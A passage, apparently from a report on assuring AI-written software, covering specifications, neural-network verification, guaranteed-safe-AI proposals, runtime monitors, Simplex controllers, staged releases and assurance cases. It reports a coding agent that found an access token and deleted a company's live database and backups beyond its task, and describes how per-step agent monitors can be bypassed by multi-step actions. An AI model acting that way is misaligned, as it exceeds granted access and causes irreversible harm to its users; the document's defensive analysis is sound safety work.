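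The specification of `largest` stays the same however often someone rewrites the loop, but such stability is harder to find in practice. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), an interview study of developers who write a specification before the code, ten participants, five of whom make tools for this way of working, described keeping specifications up to date. Six kept old ones as a record, and three threw them away once the code was finished. A specification that nobody updates soon stops being a substitute for the code. *From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (2026) proposes a tool that might help, in which maintainers edit a specification of each function and watch the matching code change beside it.

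Reuse is the strongest of the three arguments, but it works best for modest claims. Anthropic and Theorem could use essentially the same no-crash statement for every library because it omits almost everything specific to each one. A full specification of an image library would be longer, and few other programs could use it.

Specifications are easier to review than code when the property is general, or when people can agree on a simple version of the program and let agents optimise it. For the full behaviour of an ordinary program, this advantage is much less certain. Expert reviewers missed the 60 incomplete postconditions in VeriContest, where the problems are far smaller than most real software. We still lack an experiment in which similar people look for the same misunderstanding, some in the specification and some in the code.

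### Requirements that resist formal statement

For some software, there may be no coherent specification to write. Galois observes that the famous successes of verification (compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small operating-system kernels) have unusually convenient specifications. These specifications are mathematically simple, they describe a clear boundary between the system and the outside world, people agree on them, and they change little as the system develops. A web browser or a word processor has few of these advantages.

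PDF is hard to specify formally, even though it has a published standard and many working readers. Users blame the reader when a document won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty documents, and each does it slightly differently. A large share of real documents depend on these repairs. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF, and says the result neither matches what existing readers do nor defines what they ought to do.

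Usability is even harder to specify. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state what an engine must do, but there is no formula for a comfortable seat. Some parts of usability can be stated formally, such as a minimum contrast between text and background or a way back from every screen. But a program could meet all such rules and still confuse people, because whether they understand a screen depends on what they already know and expect, which a model of the program doesn't include. Users also want different things, and many find out what they want only after trying something else. A team can prove that a payment form never charges a customer twice, but it has to watch customers use the form to learn whether they can find the button that cancels an order.

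## Verifying trained neural networks

Recognising a stop sign in a photograph is hard to specify, because nobody can write a formula for what a stop sign looks like. Developers instead train a neural network on labelled examples, which gives them a working program with no readable logic. A trained network is still a fixed mathematical function, so people can prove properties of it, but so far only narrow properties of fairly small networks.

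### A short program and a long list of numbers

The program that runs a network can be very short:

```
def run(layers, values):
    for weights, biases in layers:
        values = relu(weights @ values + biases)
    return values
```

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The same code could steer an aircraft or sort photographs, depending on the weights and biases.

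Here is a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, and no biases:

output = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

A small neural network with six weights (1, −1, −1 and 1 in the first layer, 1 and 1 in the second) calculates the distance between x and y. If the second weight were 1 instead of −1, the network would return 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are 1, but the program would look the same. A person can work this out for six weights, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, considered manual reasoning impossible for large networks.

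General proof assistants such as Lean are also poorly suited to verifying neural networks. Daggitt (2026) warns that merely writing a network down in a proof assistant may crash the software. Researchers have therefore built specialised verifiers.

### Carrying ranges through the layers

Suppose x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1, and we want to prove that the output of the tiny network never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method works out the range of each quantity from the ranges before it:

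| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0 | 1 |
| x − y and y − x | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU of each difference | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 2 |

Range arithmetic covers infinitely many inputs in a few steps and shows that the output never exceeds 2. But this bound is too loose to prove the property. The true maximum is 1, which occurs when one input is 0 and the other is 1. Range arithmetic overestimates it by allowing both ReLUs to reach 1 together, when at least one of them is always 0.

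Splitting the problem into cases recovers the lost information. If x ≥ y, the second ReLU is 0 and the output is x − y, which is at most 1. If x < y, the first ReLU is 0 and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the maximum is 1 and the property holds.

Verification is difficult because each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may need to be split into two cases, so n of them can produce 2^n combinations. Ten can produce 1,024, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. In practice, splitting one ReLU often narrows the ranges enough to settle many others. Small input ranges also leave fewer ReLUs undecided, so verifiers do best on questions about small changes to an input.

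A better bound can remove the need for some splits. When the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, its output is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both ReLUs gives

output ≤ (x − y + 1)/2 + (y − x + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, giving the exact maximum without any splitting. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that this method works better because it expresses every bound in terms of the original inputs, which preserves the dependencies between quantities. When they used plain ranges for some intermediate steps, the final bounds shifted by up to 5.6 in a four-layer image classifier and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

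Straight lines still only approximate the ReLU. At z = 0, for example, the line gives 0.5 while the ReLU gives 0, and such gaps add up over many layers. Leading verifiers therefore compute bounds with straight lines first, then split the problem into cases where those bounds are too loose. If time runs out, they return "unknown".

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks replaced a lookup table of more than 2 GB with less than 3 MB of weights. Each network had 300 ReLUs, took five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scored five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out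 a bad answer between the tested points.

Two of the properties required that the system never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead. The verifier proved both for all 42 networks it checked. Another property limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The verifier proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours, with 1.5 million case splits, and ran out of time on the other four. The number of splits was a tiny fraction of the 2^300 possible cases, because splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

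A related property failed on 35 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable. The networks were biased towards repeating their previous advice, which the property had not allowed for. As with ordinary programs, a failed proof can reveal a problem with the specification.

These networks are now an easy test for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers settled all 186 standard questions about them within the limit of 116 seconds per question.

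### What verifiers can handle now

The competition gives each verifier a network, a property and a time limit. The verifier must either prove the property or produce a counterexample. Eleven teams took part in 2026, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported the year before. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 percent, although almost a third of the questions concerned very small text classifiers. These are some of its results:

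| Type of network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

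Most of the image questions concern local robustness, where the verifier has to show that no change to a particular picture within a set limit alters its label. For the vision transformers, the limit was 1/255 for each colour value, which is one step on the usual 256-level scale. Each proof applies only to the picture tested. Robustness also doesn't require the label to be right, since a network that gave every picture the same label would be perfectly robust.

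The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGG16 but left 77 unsettled for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some VGG16 questions involved changing only a single pixel and the designers of the transformer test had removed the easy questions. But transformers, the design behind most language models, contain more kinds of nonlinear function, which makes their outputs harder to bound.

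One of the text filters detects users who ask whether they are talking to a machine. The test turns such a question and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, draws the smallest box that contains them all, and checks whether the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The box also contains points that don't correspond to any actual sentence, and some of the 662 counterexamples may be such points.

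Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this may make it less accurate. One image classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 was right on 83.5 percent of unaltered test images, and provably stayed right under all such changes on 66.0 percent. For a version trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

### Trusting the verifier

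Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that a property holds is harder to check, and the competition treats it as correct unless another verifier finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 vision transformer properties, 77 more than the competition's winner, and received full marks. Its results may be correct, but the test's designers had removed most questions with known counterexamples, and they warn that the test may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The winner gave one incorrect answer, in a set of questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

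The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none and settled 3,108 questions. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code and call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI writes and people may barely read. Its record is impressive, but it would be better not to have to trust the verifier's code at all.

As with proofs about ordinary programs, the remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much smaller program can check. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker and proved that it is sound. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require these proofs eventually, but it does not yet.

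Another weakness is that many verifiers are designed for exact arithmetic, although networks run on rounded numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer rounds away the 1. A valid proof about exact arithmetic could therefore be wrong about the running network. This matters most when an output is very close to the property's limit. One entrant, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

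### The distance to large language models

Nobody can yet verify a whole large language model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, state that verifiers do not scale to the full model. Most of the paper's results concern GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, fewer than VGG16. Large open models today have thousands of times as many parameters as that version.

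Ladner and Althoff verified a much narrower property. Researchers often interpret a language model by training a simpler network, with features that people can label, to stand in for part of a layer. Ladner and Althoff calculated an upper bound on how far the stand-in could differ from the real layer when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Taking this bound into account when training the stand-in reduced the bound by about 90 percent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest.

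One proposal for covering a whole model is to verify each block of layers separately, then prove that every possible output of one block lies within the input range verified for the next. The verified ranges are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at one layer of GPT-2. More computing power might close part of the gap, but some of the properties people want may be false, and therefore impossible to prove. For example, GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token 21 percent of the time when a single word was replaced with a synonym.

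*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method that certified a property of attention, which is how a model relates tokens to one another, for 47.9 percent of 480 queries in GPT-2's second layer. The inputs could change by only 0.001. CROWN, which uses straight-line bounds, certified the property for 0.2 percent of the queries.

Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, a single layer had about 4 GB of weights, and calculating bounds for a batch of inputs took almost 27 GB. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory each needed, but larger models would need many more processors.

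Proving something about every possible prompt is harder still. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try essentially all of them. A practical verifier has to use the model's internal structure or restrict the prompts to a set with a compact description, such as a formal grammar. It would also need a formal statement of the property to prove, and nobody has one for "never helps anyone build a weapon".

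### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and others proposed a broader approach with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

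Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a 100-litre tank. The world model says that the pump adds up to 5 litres a minute, as the AI chooses, and that users draw between 0 and 3. The specification says that the tank never holds more than 100 litres. If the tank holds h litres and the AI wants to add a, the worst case is that nobody draws any water, so the verifier allows the action only if

h + a ≤ 100.

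If the tank starts at or below 100 litres, it will never overflow, whatever the AI's weights are. But this is proven only for the world model. If rain can get into the real tank, it may overflow even though the proof is valid.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme along these lines with £59 million. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes how the plan has changed. The programme was originally going to build mathematical tools, develop specialised AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the results in physical systems. Dalrymple, who then led the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it dropped the specialised systems because general models would probably soon have the same abilities. ARIA later cancelled a second round of physical demonstrations because AI progress had disproved its assumption that the most dangerous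 AI might not become openly available.

Since May 2026, the programme has concentrated on cybersecurity and an open-source toolkit for AI agents that write proofs. ARIA is providing £22 million for eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. One of the earlier teams, which works on drug supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes, and begun working with companies. ARIA has not reported an AI controlling a physical system under a quantitative guarantee. It changed course before the main demonstrations, so this doesn't show that the approach fails. But most of the new work concerns software and hardware, where the surroundings are much easier to model accurately than for a power grid or a hospital.

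### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. A small example of the problem is the verification competition's test of a flying drone's stability, in which α,β-CROWN settled all 80 questions. The test's designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a neural network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply only to that approximation.

Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. A planner can make the errors matter more because it searches for actions that score well in the model, including those that score well only because the model is wrong.

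*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the world model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution. The tank model doesn't have to predict who will take a shower, only that demand is never negative. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) adds that agents can learn models with measurable error and correct them when they deviate from reality. These are good answers for a bounded system such as a water supply, but much weaker ones for a general assistant, because the effects that matter then include whatever people do with its advice.

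Probabilistic guarantees allow for some doubt about the model they rely on, but they don't remove it. A 1 percent chance that the model is badly wrong can matter more than a proven risk of 1 in 10,000, and a stronger proof would hardly help. The same problem arises with a new software version that might be worse than the old one.

Harm can be as hard to formalise as the world. It is easy to define an overflowing tank, for example, but hard to define manipulation of a user. The usual response is again to choose bounded domains, such as the energy grid balancing, supply chain management and clinical trial design listed in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*. This is sensible, but it gives up on a guarantee for general-purpose AI.

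The most practical approach is to verify what the model produces rather than the model itself. Dalrymple suggested testing this with a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems. An AI would write the code and a machine-checked proof, so the size of the AI's network would not matter.

Checking an AI's outputs with a simple program only works when their safety can be judged without repeating the AI's task. Such a program can tell whether a pump command might overflow a tank, but it would have to recognise stop signs itself to confirm that a photograph shows one.

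## Monitoring and limiting the running system

The program that checks each pump command is a runtime monitor, a component that watches a running system and raises an alarm or intervenes when the system violates a specified condition. Assurance based on monitoring allows for failures in the main software, but it depends on detecting each serious failure in time to limit the harm.

| Method | What it observes | How fast it must act |
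|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | Each request, and the access rights of whoever sent it | Before the request takes effect |
| Runtime monitor on an AI agent | Each action the agent proposes | Before the action runs, ideally within milliseconds |
| Runtime monitor on a machine | Measurements such as speed and distance | While the machine can still reach a safe state |
| Staged release with rollback | Errors, crashes and delays on updated computers | Before the release reaches many users, usually minutes to hours |

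### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a new version goes to a few computers first and spreads only if they stay healthy. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's system for this. Every code and configuration change must pass through it on the way to live services, so it also provides a further check on changes that RADAR lands without human review.

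Many changes go first to a test environment that receives copies of real traffic, then to a few live computers or a small region, and then to larger and larger groups. At each stage the system waits for a set "bake time" and compares the updated computers with similar ones still running the old version. If the updated computers' error rate, for example, is too much higher, most of Meta's release systems automatically restore the old version, while some pause and call an engineer. The comparison group matters because traffic rises and falls during the day, so a fixed limit that suits a quiet morning may raise a false alarm every evening.

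Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour, 0.1 percent of them normally fail, and a faulty change doubles that rate. Released to every computer, the change would cause 1,000 extra failures in an hour. Released to 1 percent of them, it would cause 10, but the fault would be harder to detect. After an hour, the updated computers would have about 20 failures instead of the normal 10, which is unlikely to be chance. After six minutes, they would have about two instead of one, which could easily be chance. Smaller groups and shorter waits limit the harm at each stage but let more faults through to the next. Some faults take hours of traffic to appear, and a payroll fault that appears only at the end of the tax year would go undetected through every stage of a June release.

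False alarms are the main burden of running checks, according to KL and colleagues, because engineers stop investigating a check that often fires for no reason. Meta cut its false positive rate from 12.1 to 2.7 percent over a year, and two senior engineers who classified 500 randomly chosen failures found that the reported rate was only slightly too low. The paper does not report the rate of missed faults, which matters because loosening a check can reduce false alarms while letting more faults through. To guard against this, Meta replays a proposed check against 30 days of past data, including known incidents, so that its owner can see what it would have caught.

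Configuration changes need the same treatment as code changes. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two global outages in November and December 2025 after configuration changes reached its whole network at once. It now releases most such changes in stages. Changes to the service that runs customers' own code go to free customers first. If a server receives data it cannot read, it keeps using the last version that worked. If there is no such version, the server must either "fail open" (carry on without the feature) or "fail closed" (stop). Cloudflare chose to fail open for its bot detector because letting some bots through is better than taking websites offline. A system that checks passwords should usually fail closed.

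### Restricting what agents can do

Rollback would not have helped PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the attached backups with one command, causing a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's computer and sent the command, which Railway's system carried out immediately. Railway later recovered the data.

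No person could have noticed and intervened in nine seconds, but two simple restrictions would have helped. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's interface did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's dashboard also let users undo a deletion within 48 hours, but the programming interface the agent used did not. Both now do, so people have time to notice a mistake.

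Permissions are less useful when an agent needs a power that it could also misuse. In that case, a runtime monitor can check each proposed action against rules such as "never delete live data without approval". The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that checking a rule takes milliseconds, but that these monitors offer guarantees only one or a few steps ahead. For example, an agent might copy customer records to a temporary folder and later publish that folder, and each step could pass the check on its own.

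The survey also warns that blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that a task ends safely. If a monitor stops an agent halfway through moving records to a new database, both databases may be left incomplete.

### The Simplex design

For physical systems, the standard way to use a controller that nobody can verify is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered. It works in a loop:

1. The unverified controller, such as a neural network, proposes the next action.
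2. A verified monitor works out where that action could leave the system, and whether a simple backup controller could still keep it safe from there.
3. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup controller, which engineers have also verified, takes over.
4. The main controller gets control back only when the system is well inside the safe region, so that the two do not keep swapping.

The backup does not need to do everything the main controller does, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to the design. For example, a backup that can only brake a car is far easier to verify than a neural network that drives it across a city.

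Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Half a second passes between the monitor's decision and full braking, during which the speed stays the same. The brakes then take off at least 5 metres per second every second. At speed v, the car needs

0.5v + v²/(2 × 5)

metres to stop, which is 10 + 40 = 50 metres at 20 metres per second.

The monitor has to act before the obstacle is within 50 metres, because it checks only ten times a second and the neural network might accelerate between checks. If the car can gain at most 3 metres per second every second, in a tenth of a second it could travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second. It would then need 51.4 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to brake at any check where the obstacle is less than 53.4 metres away. For example, the network can keep control until the next check if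 the obstacle is 54 metres away, but at 52 metres the backup takes over and the car stops with 2 metres to spare.

### What makes the switch safe

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, set out formal conditions for a safe override. For the car, engineers have to prove that:

- the monitor never accepts an action that could leave the car unable to stop in time;
- from every state in the safe region, the backup can keep the car in that region;
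- the car starts in the safe region.

The safety proof then works one step at a time, like the loop invariant proof for `largest`. If the car is in the safe region now, either the network's next action keeps it there or the backup does.

The proof also assumes a set of conditions, called its validity domain. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car by only 3 metres per second every second. A car that began to brake 52 metres from the obstacle would then hit it at about 12 metres per second, even though the proof contained no mistake.

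The monitor also has to detect the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues build on a method that uses lidar, a laser distance sensor, and is proven to detect obstacles above a certain height, which depends on the distance. This sets a maximum safe speed. If detection of the smallest dangerous obstacle were guaranteed only within 50 metres, the car in the example would have to stay a little below 20 metres per second.

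The monitor and backup can fail along with the main controller if all three depend on the same parts. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore recommends that the safety argument cover shared sensors, power, processors, memory and timing. If the neural network can overload the monitor's processor, a check due every tenth of a second may run too late.

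A monitor that is cautious enough to be provably safe may brake too often. Bansal and colleagues reduce this problem by reporting the broken limit to the main controller and letting it try again before the backup takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes another option, a filter that adjusts each command just enough to keep it safe.

### A rover and a satellite

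*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tested the design on a small rover that a neural network drove along a corridor. The monitor limited the rover to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second as it approached an obstacle, and stopped it in the zone nearest the obstacle. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor limited the rover's speed and the rover finished the course.

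These tests show that the switch works on real hardware, but they are not a proof. Nesti and colleagues set the zones by experiment, and made the side zones smaller than a cautious design would use because larger ones would have kept stopping the rover in a corridor two metres wide.

A related design has been in orbit since October 2025. *LeLaR* (2025) describes a neural network that turned a small satellite to face a chosen direction. An independent monitor called the Safety Cage would shut the network off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis. The operators also limited each experiment to 15 minutes. If the monitor shut the network off, no second controller would take over. The satellite would stop issuing commands and drift, which was safe because its solar panels could power it even while it tumbled.

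*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) notes that the monitor never had to intervene in the reported experiments. This is a good result for the network but leaves the monitor largely untested in orbit. The review adds that switching to idle would not suit every machine, since a robot touching something may need to hold still or back away.

### A healthcare platform built by agents

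Most business software has no safety limit comparable to a vehicle's stopping distance, so people and agents add checks one at a time, often after something has gone wrong. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes this process on a platform that handles scheduling, payroll and note-taking help for a healthcare practice. The platform's operator had no formal software training and could not have built it alone. Coding agents wrote the code, a separate agent reviewed each change in a new session, and the operator tried the result in a private copy before approving it. The agents had no access to live data, which was subject to US health-privacy law.

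The operator could judge a page by using it, but could not see whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished. The clearest failures were in these hidden parts. Several backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced results, so it did not count missing checks. In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

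The operator did not trust a test just because it passed, so it had agents recreate specific faults to see whether the tests failed, an idea borrowed from mutation testing. Ferris and Bonilla also compared the platform's checks with four outside security references that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82 percent. This is encouraging, but the references are public, so the models may have learned them in training. Coverage also doesn't show that each check works, which is a concern because several on this platform did not.

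The study covers one operator and one platform, and relies on project records and two interviews with the operator. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the one that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same problems it did. With no comparison group, the study cannot show whether the whole arrangement reduced defects. But one case is enough to show that monitors can fail in these ways without anyone noticing.

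### Testing the checks

The four concerns that Ferris and Bonilla draw from these incidents can serve as tests of any check:

| Test | Failure on the healthcare platform | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Does it observe the outcome? | Monitors confirmed steps in making a backup | Restore a backup and open some records |
| Did it run? | An audit stopped without an alarm | Raise an alarm if no result arrives on time |
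| Are missing results visible? | The pass rate left out missing checks | Divide by the number of checks that should have run |
| Can its error do harm? | A mistaken repair disrupted normal work | Limit how often it can act, then call a person |

Missing results can make a system look healthier. Suppose 200 checks run every night, and on Monday 180 pass and 20 fail, for a pass rate of 90 percent. On Tuesday, 15 of the failing checks crash before they can report. The pass rate rises to 97 percent, or 180 of 185 results, although nobody has fixed anything. Dividing by all 200 checks instead gives 90 percent passing, 2.5 percent failing and 7.5 percent missing. This problem can easily occur because a fault that crashes a program may also crash the check on it. At Meta, each health check can include a policy for missing data, and the company flags checks that lack one.

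Large companies also have trouble with automated checks that can act on their own errors. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage at Amazon's cloud business on 19 and 20 October 2025. During recovery, new servers came into service before their network settings had reached them, so health checks sometimes failed on working equipment. The system kept removing this equipment and putting it back, which overloaded the health checks and triggered an automatic response that took more capacity out of service. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and the connection errors stopped when engineers switched off the automatic response at 9:36.

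AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity this response can remove from a single load balancer, the component that distributes traffic among servers. But if a real failure exceeded the limit, some faulty equipment would stay in service until a person stepped in.

The original fault involved a check whose result was correct when it ran but out of date when the program acted on it. Before updating a set of network addresses, a program confirmed that its plan was newer than the current one. It was then delayed for so long that another program applied a much newer plan. The first program overwrote that plan with its own, older plan, and a clean-up process deleted the older plan and every address in it.

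### What containment cannot undo

Restoring the old version of a program does not reverse what the new version has already done. Suppose a company with two million customers releases a new version to only 1 percent of them at first. If that version exposes the records of everyone it serves, 20,000 people are affected. Rollback stops further leaks, but it cannot retrieve copies that someone has already made.

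Corrupted records can go unnoticed for longer than backups are kept. Suppose a payroll program miscalculates tax for six weeks before anyone notices, and the company keeps backups for 30 days. Every backup then contains some of the wrong figures. Restoring an older backup, if the company had one, would erase six weeks of legitimate changes. The company would need a record of each change to recalculate the affected payments, and it might still have to recover money it had already paid out.

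A rollback also works only if the computer can receive it. KL and colleagues mention the CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. A computer that no longer starts cannot download the repair. A rollback may also be unable to undo physical actions, such as a robot cutting the wrong part or a valve releasing a toxic gas.

Delaying some of these actions can make them reversible. A company can hold payments or outgoing messages for an hour, as Railway now holds deletions for two days. Delay doesn't help with urgent actions such as braking. When an urgent action can't be undone, the protection has to work before the action happens, through restricted access, a verified monitor or a proof.

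A system can also stay within every limit and still do the wrong thing. For example, an autonomous ambulance could brake for every obstacle but take its patient to the wrong hospital. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested driving software with faulty high-level commands and found that safety checks on the vehicle alone did not keep the mission correct.

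## Assurance cases, standards and responsibility

Whoever decides whether to release a system usually has several pieces of evidence, such as a proof of one property, test results and a monitoring plan. An assurance case combines them into a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists five parts of an assurance case: claims, arguments, evidence, context and assumptions. A top claim rests on more specific sub-claims, which rest on evidence. The reasoning that connects them, which Holloway and Graydon call a warrant, needs as much care as the evidence. For example, 30,000 successful tests don't show that failures are rare unless the tests resemble real use. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) also calls for recording "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim,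 a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning.

### A payment service that nobody has read

Suppose coding agents have written a service that charges customers' cards for an online shop with a million orders a month, and no person has read the code. The top claim is that the service is acceptable for taking this shop's payments. The company supports it with five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
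|---|---|---|
| The specification says what the shop needs | Managers approved it after seeing 40 examples | No example showed a customer pressing "pay" twice |
| The code meets the specification | A machine-checked proof that the service never charges the same order number twice | The proof assumes that the database keeps every record |
| Other faults are rare | 30,000 failure-free tests that the agents had not seen | Real customers may behave differently |
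| The company will notice and correct errors | A nightly program compares charges with orders | The program may stop running |
| The live program is the one the company checked | The two files are identical | Someone may change the settings later |

The reasoning is that the proof rules out the worst known error, the tests show that other errors are uncommon, and the nightly comparison catches the rest. The tests support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, which still allows almost 100 faulty orders a month. The top claim therefore depends on the company finding and refunding them.

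The specification is the weakest part of the assurance case. Suppose the page is slow, a customer presses "pay" twice, and the website creates a new order number each time. The service charges the customer twice, but the theorem is still true because each order number was charged only once. The tests pass because they also count one charge per order number as correct, and the nightly program finds an order for every charge. All three checks miss the error because they rely on the same mistaken definition of an order, so a longer proof or more tests of the same kind would not help.

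*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three ways to deal with a doubt: defeat it, mitigate it, or accept it as a residual doubt. The company could defeat the doubt by showing that the website never creates two order numbers for one basket. It could mitigate the doubt by holding any second charge for the same amount to the same card within ten minutes and asking the customer about it. Or it could accept the risk and refund people who complain. Holding the charge is probably the best option because it doesn't rely on order numbers.

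Small doubts also add up. If the top claim needs all five sub-claims and the company is 95 percent confident in each, its confidence in all five could be as low as 75 percent. If the doubts were independent, it would be 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. Even these figures are too optimistic, because nobody has a good way to quantify confidence that the specification is right.

### Biased arguments and unreadable evidence

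The company that wants to release the service also writes the argument for releasing it, so it may look mainly for supporting evidence. *Assurance 2.0* is partly a response to this confirmation bias and proposes a systematic search for defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests some doubts to start with, including hazards that the case leaves out and personal bias in the case.

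However, a list of doubts can make an assurance case look more rigorous than it is. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to write confidence as x|y, where y is the number of doubts and x is the number resolved. If the company had resolved every doubt in the table except the one about pressing "pay" twice, it would score 4|5. By adding and resolving 15 trivial doubts, it could raise the score to 19|20, even though the software could still charge the customer twice.

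*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and about confidence numbers that assurance-case authors can manipulate. It proposes recording each doubt's reasoning, assumptions and possible impact, especially when the authors dismiss the doubt, so reviewers can check that decision. This should help, but the authors still choose which doubts to record. A separate team that gets credit for finding faults would have more reason to look for inconvenient ones.

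The size of an assurance case is also a problem. Holloway and Graydon's 191-page report mainly spells out the general arguments behind two aviation documents, before anyone adds evidence about a particular aircraft. AI-written software can come with millions of lines of proof and test records, so the people approving it may be no more able to read the evidence than the code.

The most practical remedy is to divide the work. A proof checker can check the proof, a simple program can confirm that every planned test ran, and people can read a random sample of the rest. The top-level argument should be short enough for one person to read in full. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) proposes using logic programming to analyse the argument. Such a tool may find a contradiction or a missing step, but it can't establish that a customer who presses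 "pay" twice wants only one order.

### Aviation's levels and objectives

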